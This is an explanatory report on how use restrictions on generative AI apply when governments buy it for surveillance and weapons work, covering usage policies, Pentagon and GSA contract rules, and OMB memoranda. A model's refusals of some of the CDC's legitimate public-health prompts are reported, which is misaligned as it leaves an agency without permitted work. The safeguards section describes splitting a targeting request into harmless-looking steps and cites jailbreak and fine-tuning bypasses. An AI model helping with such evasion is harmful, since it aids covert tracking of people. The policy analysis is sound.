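# Restricting surveillance and weapons uses when governments buy or build generative AI

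## What does it mean to restrict surveillance and weapons uses of generative AI?

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images, sound or code on request, after training on very large collections of such material. The best-known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. Companies build them for the general market, and governments buy them too. In December 2025 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) opened GenAI.mil, an internal portal to commercial models. Harper (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* that 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used the portal by September 2026. The Pentagon introduced it for back-office work and similar tasks, and officials plan to extend the newest models to its secret and top secret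 networks.

The US military also uses some of the same models to help choose what to bomb. In June 2026, AFP quoted sworn testimony by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, that a version of Grok was in use within Project Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting program, which first ran on Claude (*Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, Space War).

A use restriction is a rule that forbids or limits a particular use of a model. It may be part of a company policy, a contract, a law or the software itself. It matters what the rule can guarantee, who would notice a breach, and who can lift the rule.

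### Why a model is harder to restrict than a camera or a missile

A missile has one purpose, and a government can require a licence to export it. A surveillance camera is a less clear case because the same camera can guard a shop, but it is still installed in a particular place and pointed at something. A language model is much harder to control. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that AI systems contain no distinctive hardware or software that a state could control without also hampering ordinary computing. They argue that training data is what distinguishes one system from another.

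The same abilities are also useful in civilian, intelligence and military work. A model that can summarise a long procurement file can summarise a week of intercepted mail, and one that can help a pension office work out whether "K. Osei" and "Katherine Osei" are the same person can do the same for an intelligence unit. For *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot assistant to list military applications, assessed its answers, and examined which applications a developer could build on Microsoft's commercial cloud. They concluded that summarising and generating text directly serve many of these applications. If they are right, a developer cannot remove the military capability without also impairing the office tool.

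Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider removing personal information from training data, and that militaries may need to keep their AI systems entirely separate from commercial models. Removing personal data would make it harder to extract facts about individuals from the model itself, but would do little to stop an agency from pasting its own intercepts into the prompt. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulators target use cases and impact, and most of the restrictions now in force or in dispute follow that approach. This approach is weak in practice because developers usually cannot see how their models are used.

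### Two recommendations and their source

Solaiman, Talat and colleagues write that developers can restrict surveillance and weaponization as use cases when they release a generative AI system or when a customer procures one. They add that government development of generative AI for these purposes "requires additional protocols". They do not list the protocols, but they mention ethical commitments by militaries, joint commitments between countries, and international humanitarian law. These points come from a short part of *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023, revised 2024), a long guide to measuring how generative AI affects people.

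Two of their observations complicate the advice. The first is that "military use is not inherently weaponization", and that the risk depends on the use case and the government's interest. Recent Pentagon practice supports this. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes staff using AI to draft reports for Congress, and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) covers a trial in which AI helps classify documents. A rule against weapons use would permit both, unlike a rule against all military use, but someone would have to decide what counts as weapons use.

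Solaiman and colleagues also observe that outsiders struggle to track or evaluate a system when a government deploys it covertly or under a non-disclosure agreement. As a fallback, they suggest counting devices sold or systems deployed, which they call a brute force measure. Such a count shows how far a system has spread but very little about what people do with it. For example, GenAI.mil's total of 1.7 million users would be the same whether they were writing memos or sifting intercepted communications.

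The paper cites one source for the claim that developers can restrict these uses, a post from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models titled *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024). The post examined the usage policies of 30 developers. A usage policy is a developer's published list of uses that customers agree not to make of its models. Klyman's later, fuller paper of the same name counted 127 distinct prohibited uses across the 30 policies. Seven policies explicitly named weapons and seven named surveillance, while 26 named misinformation.

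The source shows that developers are free to forbid these uses and that a minority had done so by 2024. Klyman is sceptical that the bans work. Of ten leading developers in a 2023 transparency survey, only three disclosed how they enforced their policies. Klyman also warns that a weapons maker might negotiate a private contract more permissive than the public policy, which would mislead regulators and the public.

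### What counts as a surveillance use

A surveillance use is one in which a model helps to collect or analyse information about people in order to watch them. The definition includes analysis because a rule that covered only collection would not apply to an agency that uses a model to analyse records it already holds. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors, treats "AI-enabled data collection and analysis" as a single subject in its *AI one pager for Governments*.

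The simplest example is transcribing intercepts. The model turns recorded calls into text, translates them, and pulls out names, numbers and places. An agency with fifty linguists can listen to only a few of its million recordings, and the model removes this labour shortage. Record linking joins entries from separate databases that refer to the same person, such as a phone subscription, a border crossing and a car registration, despite different spellings or missing fields. Profiling infers something that isn't in any of the records, such as a person's politics or how likely they are to attend a protest.

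Mass domestic surveillance, a phrase at the centre of recent disputes, means large-scale surveillance of people inside the country. Contracts and laws differ on what it covers.

### Weapons uses as a scale

Weapons uses are easier to understand as a scale than as a category. Logistics is at the mild end, and includes ordering spare parts, scheduling repairs and routing fuel. Planning comes next, with a model drafting possible courses of action for a commander. Further along, a model can propose targets, and at the far end it can take part in the decision to fire. An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once it has been activated.

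The US military is buying generative AI for uses well beyond logistics. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) searched procurement databases, defence news and company statements for contracts awarded in 2024 and 2025 that involved language models or other generative AI in planning, targeting, intelligence fusion or operational decisions. Some documents did not name a model, so the author had to infer one from the functions described, which suggests how little outsiders can learn from contract records.

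The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets, and it supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026). In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says the military mainly uses such systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

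A restriction on autonomous weapons would not cover this step, because proposing a target is not firing at it. In testimony carried by Space War, Stanley credited Maven with enabling strikes on 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, or roughly one every three minutes. Many teams work in parallel, so the figure does not show how long anyone considered a given strike. It also covers Maven as a whole and does not isolate Grok's contribution. Still, the pace makes the distinction between proposing and firing less reassuring, because it suggests that the amount of deliberation can vary widely even when a human makes the decision.

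Surveillance and weapons uses also overlap. Militaries have one term, ISTAR, for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. Khlaaf and colleagues point to three systems used in Gaza that drew on personal information: Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy. None is a general-purpose model, but the researchers regard them as a precedent for how militaries may use one. If a supplier bans weapons uses but permits surveillance, its model may therefore still be used in the early stages of targeting.

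### The parties, and five places for a limit

Several parties usually stand between a model and its end user, the analyst or officer who types a request. The developer trains the model, a cloud host runs it on its servers, and an integrator builds it into its own product, which a government agency buys. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) cites a November 2024 arrangement in which Anthropic was the developer, Amazon Web Services the host and Palantir the integrator, with US intelligence and defence agencies as customers. In such a chain, the developer may have no direct contract with the agency.

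Suppose a military intelligence unit has bought an analysis tool from an integrator. An analyst uploads 4,000 phone messages, a month of mobile phone locations and a vehicle register from a foreign city. The analyst asks the model to match the data to individuals, list the twenty people most likely to carry money for an armed group, and say where each usually spends the night. The list might go to a court, to border police or to officers who plan air strikes, and nothing in the request shows which. Five things can limit this use: a refusal to sell, the usage policy, the contract, a technical safeguard, and public law.

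Refusing the sale is the bluntest of these. Google did this in 2018, when it announced that it would give up its work on Project Maven. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) recounts the episode and adds that many AI firms avoid the Pentagon because its contracting is slow and awkward. If the developer in the example had refused, the analyst's request would probably have gone to another model. Maven continued without Google, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that when Anthropic held to its limits in 2026, the Pentagon prepared to move all classified AI work off the company's models by October. A refusal also takes the translation tool away from the payroll office. And a company that refuses can change its mind; Google's Gemini, for example,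 is now on GenAI.mil.

If the developer does sell, its usage policy may forbid the request. In 2024 Google's policy prohibited "tracking or monitoring people without their consent", which describes the analyst's task fairly well. Developers make these policies binding through their terms of service or licences, and can limit or close the account of a customer who breaches them. But the unit in the example signed with the integrator, and the host has its own policy. Klyman found little evidence that hosts and other intermediaries enforce the developers' policies. Doing so would be awkward because the policies differ. Amazon's cloud carried models from seven developers in 2024, and Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six developers' policies on fewer than 60% of the prohibited-use categories.

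The contract determines whether the developer's usage policy applies to the agency. The developer can require the integrator to pass the policy's prohibitions on to the agency, or it can grant an exception. An agency with enough bargaining power may insist on an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use the model for any purpose the law allows, even if the usage policy prohibits it. Under that clause, the analyst's request no longer breaches the developer's terms. Outsiders would not know about the clause, because these contracts are seldom public.

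A technical safeguard works on the request itself, without involving a lawyer. Developers can train a model to refuse certain prompts, or run a classifier, a second program that screens prompts or answers and blocks those it flags. In the analyst's request, the words "armed group" and "spends the night" might trigger a refusal. The analyst could then ask for the same thing in steps that each look like office work: merge these two tables, remove the duplicates, find the most frequent location between midnight and five. A classifier strict enough to catch these steps would also obstruct a fraud investigator or a charity tracing missing people. Klyman cites experiments in which users got past safeguards with unusual dialects or appeals to authority, and others in which further training removed the refusals.

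Public law binds the agency whichever model it uses, and it can govern what the unit does with the list, which the other limits mostly do not. The Global Network Initiative asks that AI-enabled surveillance have a legal basis, transparency, independent oversight and a remedy for misuse. The legality of the analyst's request could depend on how the unit obtained the messages and whether any of the twenty people is a citizen. A strike on one of them would raise separate questions under the law of war. A legislature can later repeal a law it passed. Courts, inspectors and legislators can enforce these rules only if they learn of the case, so the secrecy that worried Solaiman and colleagues is a problem here too.

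If the unit had trained its own model, there would be no supplier to refuse the sale, write the policy or hold out for a better contract, and the unit could switch off any safeguard it had installed. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, leaves the unit in nearly the same position. The licence may still forbid the request, but the developer has few ways of finding out about it. Public law and the government's internal rules would have to provide almost all the restrictions, which is a good reason to ask for additional protocols when the state builds the model.

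## What do AI developers' own rules forbid, and how have they changed?

Usage policies are the easiest of these limits to inspect because developers publish them. Each developer chooses its own prohibitions, and five US developers that have opened their models to national security customers have quite different rules.

### The public policies in late 2026

The most detailed rules are in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026. Customers may not design, produce or test weapons, write or run software for targeting or fire control, or mount weapons on drones. They also may not track people without consent through their location, communications or associations. Analysing data collected earlier counts as tracking, so the rule applies even when an agency already holds the records. The examples of forbidden tracking include facial recognition, predictive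 policing and "battlefield management".

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use", including for conventional weapons. They also forbid customers to monitor or profile people's private information without authorisation, or to use biometrics to identify people in public places in real time. National security, intelligence and law enforcement customers need OpenAI's approval before they use its models for those purposes.

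The other three sets of rules are looser or less detailed. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) still bans tracking people without consent, as well as content that facilitates violence, but it has no rule on weapons. xAI now publishes its rules under another name, and SpaceXSI (2026) forbids espionage in the same line as scamming and spamming. It bans developing weapons of mass destruction but not conventional weapons, though a general ban on "critically harming" human life might cover some uses of them.

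Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans military and warfare uses, espionage, and anything subject to US arms-export regulations. A government agency whose use is banned can email Meta, which considers such requests case by case, according to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. These rules apply to the downloadable Llama models. Meta's hosted service has its own terms, which Meta extended beyond Llama in July 2026, as ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026) records.

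| Developer | Rule on surveillance | Rule on weapons | Exception for governments | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No tracking without consent, live or from stored data | No design, production or testing; no targeting software | Tailored contracts with certain government customers | 12 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | No unauthorised monitoring or profiling; no live biometric identification in public | No development, procurement or use | Case-by-case approval | 20 November 2026 |
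| Google | No tracking or monitoring without consent | None specific | None specific; general exception where public benefit outweighs harm | 17 December 2024 |
| Meta (Llama 4) | No espionage | No military or warfare use | Case-by-case requests | Undated, issued with Llama 4 |
| SpaceXSI (xAI) | No espionage or stalking | No weapons of mass destruction | None stated | 14 August 2026 |

The analyst in the earlier example wants to use a model to pick out twenty suspected couriers and find where each one sleeps. An ordinary customer who tried this would breach at least four of the five policies, and arguably SpaceXSI's ban on espionage as well, though a military customer might have an exception.

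Meta bans military use as a whole, so its rules exclude an air force's spare-parts office as well as its bomber crews. Anthropic restricts particular activities and excludes no industry, so the same office could use Claude without special permission. Meta's ban is harder to maintain, even though it looks stricter, because a military customer needs an exception for even the mildest task.

### From Project Maven to the national security market

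Employee protests in 2018 led Google to end its work on Project Maven and to adopt AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. These principles were commitments about Google's own conduct, unlike a usage policy, which governs customers.

Google removed both bans in February 2025. TweakTown's *Google backpedals on promise to not create AI for use in weapons* describes the replacement as broader and vaguer, with an emphasis on human oversight and international law, and links the change to AI's evolution into a general-purpose technology. Google's policy for customers has no weapons rule either, so neither document now explicitly bans weapons.

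OpenAI had changed its policy a year earlier. Until January 2024, it banned "military and warfare" uses outright. Sumability's *OpenAI Drops Ban on Using AI for National Security Purposes* says the company lifted the ban because it wanted to discuss cybersecurity tools for protecting critical infrastructure. That is a fairly narrow reason for lifting a general ban, and OpenAI could have written an exception for cyber defence. The company's own changelog does not mention the military. Its entry for 10 January 2024 describes an update to make the policies "clearer" and add "more service-specific guidance". A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed in October 2025 requires the company's review and approval for national security and intelligence work.

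Meta followed in November 2024, opening Llama to US national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Oracle. TechRadar's *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model* describes one of Meta's examples, a project with Oracle to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster.

Meta's announcement came after, and may have been a response to, a Reuters report that Chinese researchers had built ChatBIT, a question-answering tool for military use, on an early Llama model. Two of the three institutions involved belonged to the Chinese military's main research body, according to TweakTown. Meta's ban had not stopped them because anyone can download Llama, but it did bind American contractors who followed the licence. The later Llama 4 policy still contains the ban, and American agencies work under an exception.

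### A second policy for government customers

Anthropic wrote exceptions to its rules rather than deleting a military ban. In its 2024 announcement *Expanding access to Claude for government*, the company allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were fighting human trafficking, exposing covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military activity early enough for diplomats to try to prevent it. Anthropic kept its bans on censorship, malicious cyber operations, and designing or using weapons. The exceptions covered only models at the second level of its risk scale.

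The exceptions then grew. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes the later version. The Pentagon used Claude through contractors' platforms, and as of January 2026 those contractors had agreed to a policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In negotiations that began in autumn 2025, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but refused to drop those two.

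The two surviving prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, are much narrower than the public rules on the same subjects. The public policy forbids using Claude to track anyone without consent. The ban on mass surveillance does not protect foreigners, and it might not protect a single American whom an agency chooses to follow. The public policy also forbids targeting software of any kind, while the weapons ban covers only lethal autonomous warfare.

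A separate policy can be justified for civilian agencies as well as the military, because restrictions designed for the general public will sometimes obstruct an institution with a legitimate reason to ask about dangerous things. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adapt the service to the agency's mission. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence in the record that the agency thought the limits were malicious or even careless.

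OpenAI has one policy and grants exceptions to it. Since November 2026, its approved national security and police customers have also had to comply with principles that the company published in July. OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, or uses that evade legal oversight. Targeting is "not categorically disallowed" for these customers, although a private customer who asked the same model to help aim a weapon would breach the policy. OpenAI applies "heightened scrutiny" to systems that automate substantial parts of targeting, but a human need not approve each action if humans have made informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other conditions of use.

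xAI's case shows how little a published policy may reveal. SpaceXSI's policy has no stated exception for governments, and it forbids espionage. Yet the company accepted an "all lawful use" standard for the military's classified systems, which opens Grok to weapons development and intelligence analysis, according to Briefly's *Elon Musk's xAI Signs Deal to Bring Grok Into Classified Military Systems*. A reader of the public rules would have guessed the opposite.

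### Police and immigration enforcement

The first public quarrel over these rules was about policing. In 2025 the news site Semafor reported that US law enforcement agencies, including the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, felt hampered by Anthropic's refusal to allow surveillance. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* summarised the report and described the Trump administration as angry about the refusal. It also cast doubt on Anthropic's motives, treating the limits partly as an attempt to stand out from competitors.

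The dispute arose because Anthropic's exceptions covered foreign intelligence, which is of little use to an agency that investigates people at home. Police agencies also have legal powers to watch residents of the country, so "we only do what the law allows" is a stronger argument from the FBI than from a private company, though a supplier may still not want to support a lawful use.

Anthropic's earlier policy combined restrictions on law enforcement use with exceptions for back-office tools and some analytical applications, and the company admitted that customers sometimes struggled to tell what it permitted. Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, published in August 2025, reworded the rules without changing what they allowed, and kept the restrictions on surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring. The 2026 version states more explicitly that nobody may use Claude to make or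 suggest decisions about whom to investigate, charge or arrest. Police may still use it for legal research.

OpenAI has also expanded its approval requirement, which covered national security and intelligence in the October 2025 printout and includes law enforcement in the November 2026 policy. OpenAI also forbids customers to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personal traits. European law may have influenced such rules. Somantix Ledger's *The Rest*, a digest of changes to terms of service, reports that Meta copied six prohibitions from the EU's AI Act into its worldwide policy for Meta AI, including bans on predictive policing and on scraping faces to build recognition databases. If so, those prohibitions also apply, at least on paper, to American police who use Meta AI.

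### What moved the rules

Staff protest has the clearest record of tightening a rule, since it produced Google's two explicit bans in 2018, which lasted about seven years. Before publishing its 2026 principles, OpenAI held listening sessions across the company and had help from an outside national security expert, David Kris, according to its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). The principles still allow some targeting and offensive military operations, so the consultation didn't produce bans like Google's.

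Developers can also tighten their policies after finding misuse. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) attributes some of its new wording to misuse the company had observed over the past year, including in weapons development and surveillance. *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, cites an article in The Verge in reporting that the company had found several attempts to use Claude to write guidance or control software for weapons. Anthropic presented most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules.

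Companies mostly justify loosening their rules on national security grounds. OpenAI argues in its principles that if authoritarian states obtain advanced AI while the United States and its allies go without, the balance of power could shift against democracy and human rights. It adds that elected institutions, not a small group of private actors, should decide how governments use AI.

The ChatBIT episode lends some support to the first part of this argument, since Meta's ban seems to have restrained only the people willing to obey it. The argument supports selling to democratic governments, but it doesn't show that a developer should drop any particular limit. A democracy can have the best model available and still accept a rule that forbids using it against its own residents. OpenAI evidently agrees, because it kept such a rule.

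Critics have focused on the second part, the deference to law. In a June 2026 reply to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) listed mass domestic surveillance among the severe forms of illegal activity it prohibits. This is reassuring only if the law forbids the surveillance people are worried about. The Astral Codex Ten post *All Lawful Use* argues that current US law on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons has wide loopholes, and that the Pentagon can change many of the relevant rules whenever it likes. Anthropic similarly told the Pentagon that AI makes possible surveillance of Americans that existing law was not written to address. OpenAI answers that it supports new legislation on both subjects, which is a reasonable long-term answer but does not settle what should happen before the legislation passes.

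No company cites revenue as its reason for changing its rules, and the evidence that revenue played a part is mixed. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, which plausibly gave the company an incentive to accommodate the Pentagon. Anthropic did accept most of what it wanted, but then risked the business by keeping two prohibitions, a choice that revenue alone would not explain.

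The effect of competition is easier to see. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns. When a buyer can choose among several similar models, the supplier with the fewest conditions has an advantage. This pressure affects private contracts more than published policies. Google and OpenAI removed their published bans before the 2026 dispute, and SpaceXSI's public policy still forbids espionage despite xAI's deal.

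### Why a company can change its policy at will

A usage policy binds the customer but not the developer. The business version of xAI's *Terms of Service* requires customers to comply with the acceptable use policy "as it may be updated from time to time", so a customer who signs once has accepted future versions too. The developer does not promise to keep any prohibition in place. The people a surveillance rule protects have no contract to invoke if the company relaxes it.

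AI developers change their rules often. OpenAI's changelog lists fourteen changes between February 2021 and October 2026. OpenAI announced the latest on 21 October, thirty days before it took effect, and Anthropic gave five weeks' notice of its own latest change. Either company could loosen a rule with the same notice. A customer with enough leverage can negotiate a contract that fixes the terms, but most customers cannot, and the public has no part in those negotiations. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI itself has criticised other developers for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work.

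A developer can also change what its policy means in practice without editing it. Google may make an exception wherever it finds that public benefit outweighs harm. Anthropic may tailor a government contract if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. OpenAI compares its approvals to common law, in which each decision becomes a precedent for later ones. It has promised to share these precedents within the company and to communicate any resulting changes to its principles, but not to publish the precedents themselves, as courts do. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the principle on targeting which targeting systems OpenAI has approved.

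## What limits do laws and purchasing rules place on government buyers?

No developer has to keep the rules it publishes, and outsiders often cannot see which exceptions it has granted. Some government rules restrict agencies directly, for example by requiring police to get a judge's permission before they scan a crowd for a wanted person. Others prevent suppliers from limiting how agencies use their products, by requiring contracts under which the supplier's usage policy has no effect. An agency can be subject to both kinds of rules, so a police force may have a contract that permits every lawful use even though its country's law permits very little face-scanning.

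The US rule that caused the most trouble in 2026 restricts suppliers.

### The Pentagon's order of January 2026

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon's acquisition chief 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into any Pentagon contract for AI services. That deadline passed on 8 July. The memorandum also requires the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

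Once a supplier has signed the contract language, it can't object that its usage policy forbids targeting software. The requirement about models applies earlier, when officials choose a supplier. Taken literally, it excludes any developer whose policy could interfere with a lawful mission. A private exception seems to be enough in practice, judging by xAI's deal for Grok. Anthropic would not grant one that broad, which led to an open dispute.

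An "any lawful use" clause gives the Pentagon no new legal powers, but it prevents the supplier from restricting legal uses. The people affected by those uses then have only the law to protect them, and some of the most important rules, including those on autonomous weapons, are in a directive that the Pentagon itself can revise.

Other parts of the memorandum weaken checks inside the Pentagon. Hegseth set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The memorandum names testing, certification and contracting among the areas where officials should remove "blockers". It does not require the board to publish its waivers. Hegseth also wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to examine them.

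The provisions on data have drawn less attention but may matter as much for surveillance, because how much a model can intrude on people's privacy by linking records depends on which records it can access. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office can order the release of any Pentagon data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and an office that denies its request must justify the denial to a senior official within seven days.

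Hegseth also ordered program managers to buy systems whose parts another company can replace without the main contractor's help. This is sensible engineering, and it also makes a supplier with objections easier to replace. On 5 June the president issued a similar order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that it gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors".

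### The reasons for the order, and an objection from procurement law

Pentagon officials justify the strategy mostly by the need for speed. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Michael has also argued that the Pentagon has long underused AI. Hegseth argues more bluntly that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

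This is a better argument for buying quickly than for overriding usage policies. A policy slows an operation only if someone has to ask the company for permission or the model refuses a request partway through. Both can happen, and a commander has good reason not to rely on software that may refuse a request. But a narrow prohibition known in advance, such as a ban on weapons that fire without a human decision, would delay most operations very little. The better argument for the clause, which would hold even if there were no race, is that a private company should not be able to veto what a democratic government may lawfully do.

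*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a 2026 commentary on government contracts law, criticises the strategy for assuming that more oversight must mean less speed. Testing and contract review used to be the starting point for any purchase, but the new board lets officials negotiate them away. The article also objects that "any lawful use" language shifts risk management from the supplier to the government while retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking its purchasing staff. The remaining contracting officers must now select models partly for "objectivity", which the memorandum does not define, and they have no method for checking whether a model complies.

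A defender of the memorandum could fairly argue that the government should carry this risk because, unlike the supplier, it answers to courts and voters. But that does not address the shortage of staff. If a developer's reviewers no longer examine a use and the Pentagon has too few people to do so, nobody will examine it. The seriousness of this gap depends on how often the board grants waivers and what it waives, and outsiders have no regular way to learn either.

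### A draft clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy from. On 6 March 2026, it issued a draft clause that would have extended the Pentagon's approach to civilian government, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that the draft came soon after the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

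GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would give the government an irrevocable licence, lasting as long as the contract, to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The clause would prevail over any conflicting terms set by the contractor or the model's provider. These provisions resemble the Pentagon's order, but the draft also covers how the software behaves. The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of either company's discretionary policies. Suppliers would not, however, have to retrain the model or alter its weights, the numerical parameters it acquired in training.

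The draft's effect depends on where a refusal comes from. If a separate classifier blocks the request, the supplier can switch it off without changing the model, so the draft seems to require that. If the model was trained to refuse, the supplier might have to retrain it to stop the refusals, which the draft says it need not do. A developer could therefore keep a restriction by training it into the model, though this makes the restriction less precise and harder to adjust. The word "discretionary" also leaves room for refusals that a law requires.

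Such a clause would have given the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention a clearer right to complain about Claude's refusals, but the adapted service the agency got was a more precise remedy. The draft offers the same remedy to an epidemiologist who asks about a pathogen and an immigration officer who asks for a list of people who attended a rally, as long as both requests are lawful.

The draft would make a contractor that resells someone else's model responsible for the model provider's compliance, even though the contractor may have obtained the model under standard terms, which the law firm Baker Botts describes as a non-negotiable click-through agreement. The firm concludes that the clause overrides vendors' safety policies.

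The draft also affects who could notice a breach. It would restrict human review of government data to what is strictly necessary to run the service or respond to an incident, with a log that the government can see. The developer's staff could therefore not read an agency's prompts to check whether it was following the usage policy. The agency would receive summaries of the system's intermediate steps, the sources the system retrieved, and notice within seven days of changes that weaken its safety guardrails. If the agency uses the system well, its inspector general could reconstruct what happened, but nobody outside the agency could do so without its cooperation.

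One paragraph would allow an agency and a contractor to agree, for an individual order, to revise the section that contains both the licence and the sentence on refusals. A cautious agency could therefore accept a supplier's limits, but the default would favour the government, and the supplier would have to bargain for every exception.

Industry objected strongly, and GSA published a much-changed version of the clause on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a narrower licence, limited to the purposes and scope of work in the contract and to the model's commercially available features. The clause would now apply only when a language model processes government data, and not when the model is a minor part of another product. It also sets separate obligations for the developer, host, integrator and service provider, which is closer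 to how these products reach an agency.

The licence in the March text would have let an agency that bought a model to summarise grant applications use it for any other lawful task, but the June version would limit the agency to the job described in the contract. Under the June text, a supplier might also argue that "commercially available" features include the model's ordinary refusals. Crowell & Moring's account does not mention the sentence on refusals, so it is unclear from that account whether the revision kept it. The revised clause was still a proposal when Pullin and colleagues wrote on 20 July, with comments due on 3 August.

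### What civilian agencies have to check

The rules that restrict civilian agencies come mainly from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. In April 2025, OMB issued memoranda M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it.

M-25-21 requires checks on "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to important services. The memorandum presumes that some uses qualify, including biometric identification in public places and several law enforcement uses. The agency must test such a system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the system afterwards and train its operators. It must also provide human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal, and consider feedback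 from users and the public. If a system does not comply, the agency is supposed to stop using it.

Much depends on how an agency reads the words "principal basis". Suppose an immigration office has a model read social media posts and rank people for investigation, and an officer then opens the files from the top. The office could argue that the officer makes the decision and the ranking is only an aid, even though the ranking determines who is investigated. The agency would also be judging that argument itself, at least at first, because it classifies its own uses. Its chief AI officer can waive a required check, but has to report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary.

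The companion memorandum, M-25-22, requires contracts for systems with high-impact uses to give agencies the access and information they need to carry out these checks. The GSA's March draft included a similar requirement that contractors supply enough documentation for the agency to complete its impact assessment. In December 2025, OMB added guidance that, according to Crowell & Moring, imposes disclosure duties on AI contractors to keep "ideological biases" out of the models agencies buy. That guidance concerns model outputs and has little to do with whom an agency may watch.

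These memoranda don't cover AI that is part of a national security system. US law defines such systems by their function, including those used for intelligence activities, command and control of military forces, and weapons, but not those used for routine administration such as payroll and personnel. The analyst who wants to find twenty couriers would therefore not need an impact assessment under M-25-21, but the pension office that matches two spellings of a name might.

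Congress has done only a little to fill this gap. Under an earlier defence authorization act, intelligence agencies must track how their AI systems perform, including whether their use is fair and lawful, and develop tests for publicly available models. Tech Policy Press called that framework "threadbare" compared with the Biden White House's 2024 guidance, which identified specific risks for national security agencies to reduce.

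OMB can also change its memoranda without asking Congress. M-25-21 itself replaced a Biden-era memorandum that was barely a year old.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is harder to undo because the European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree to any amendment. It binds companies that supply AI systems as well as the public bodies that use them. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain practices.

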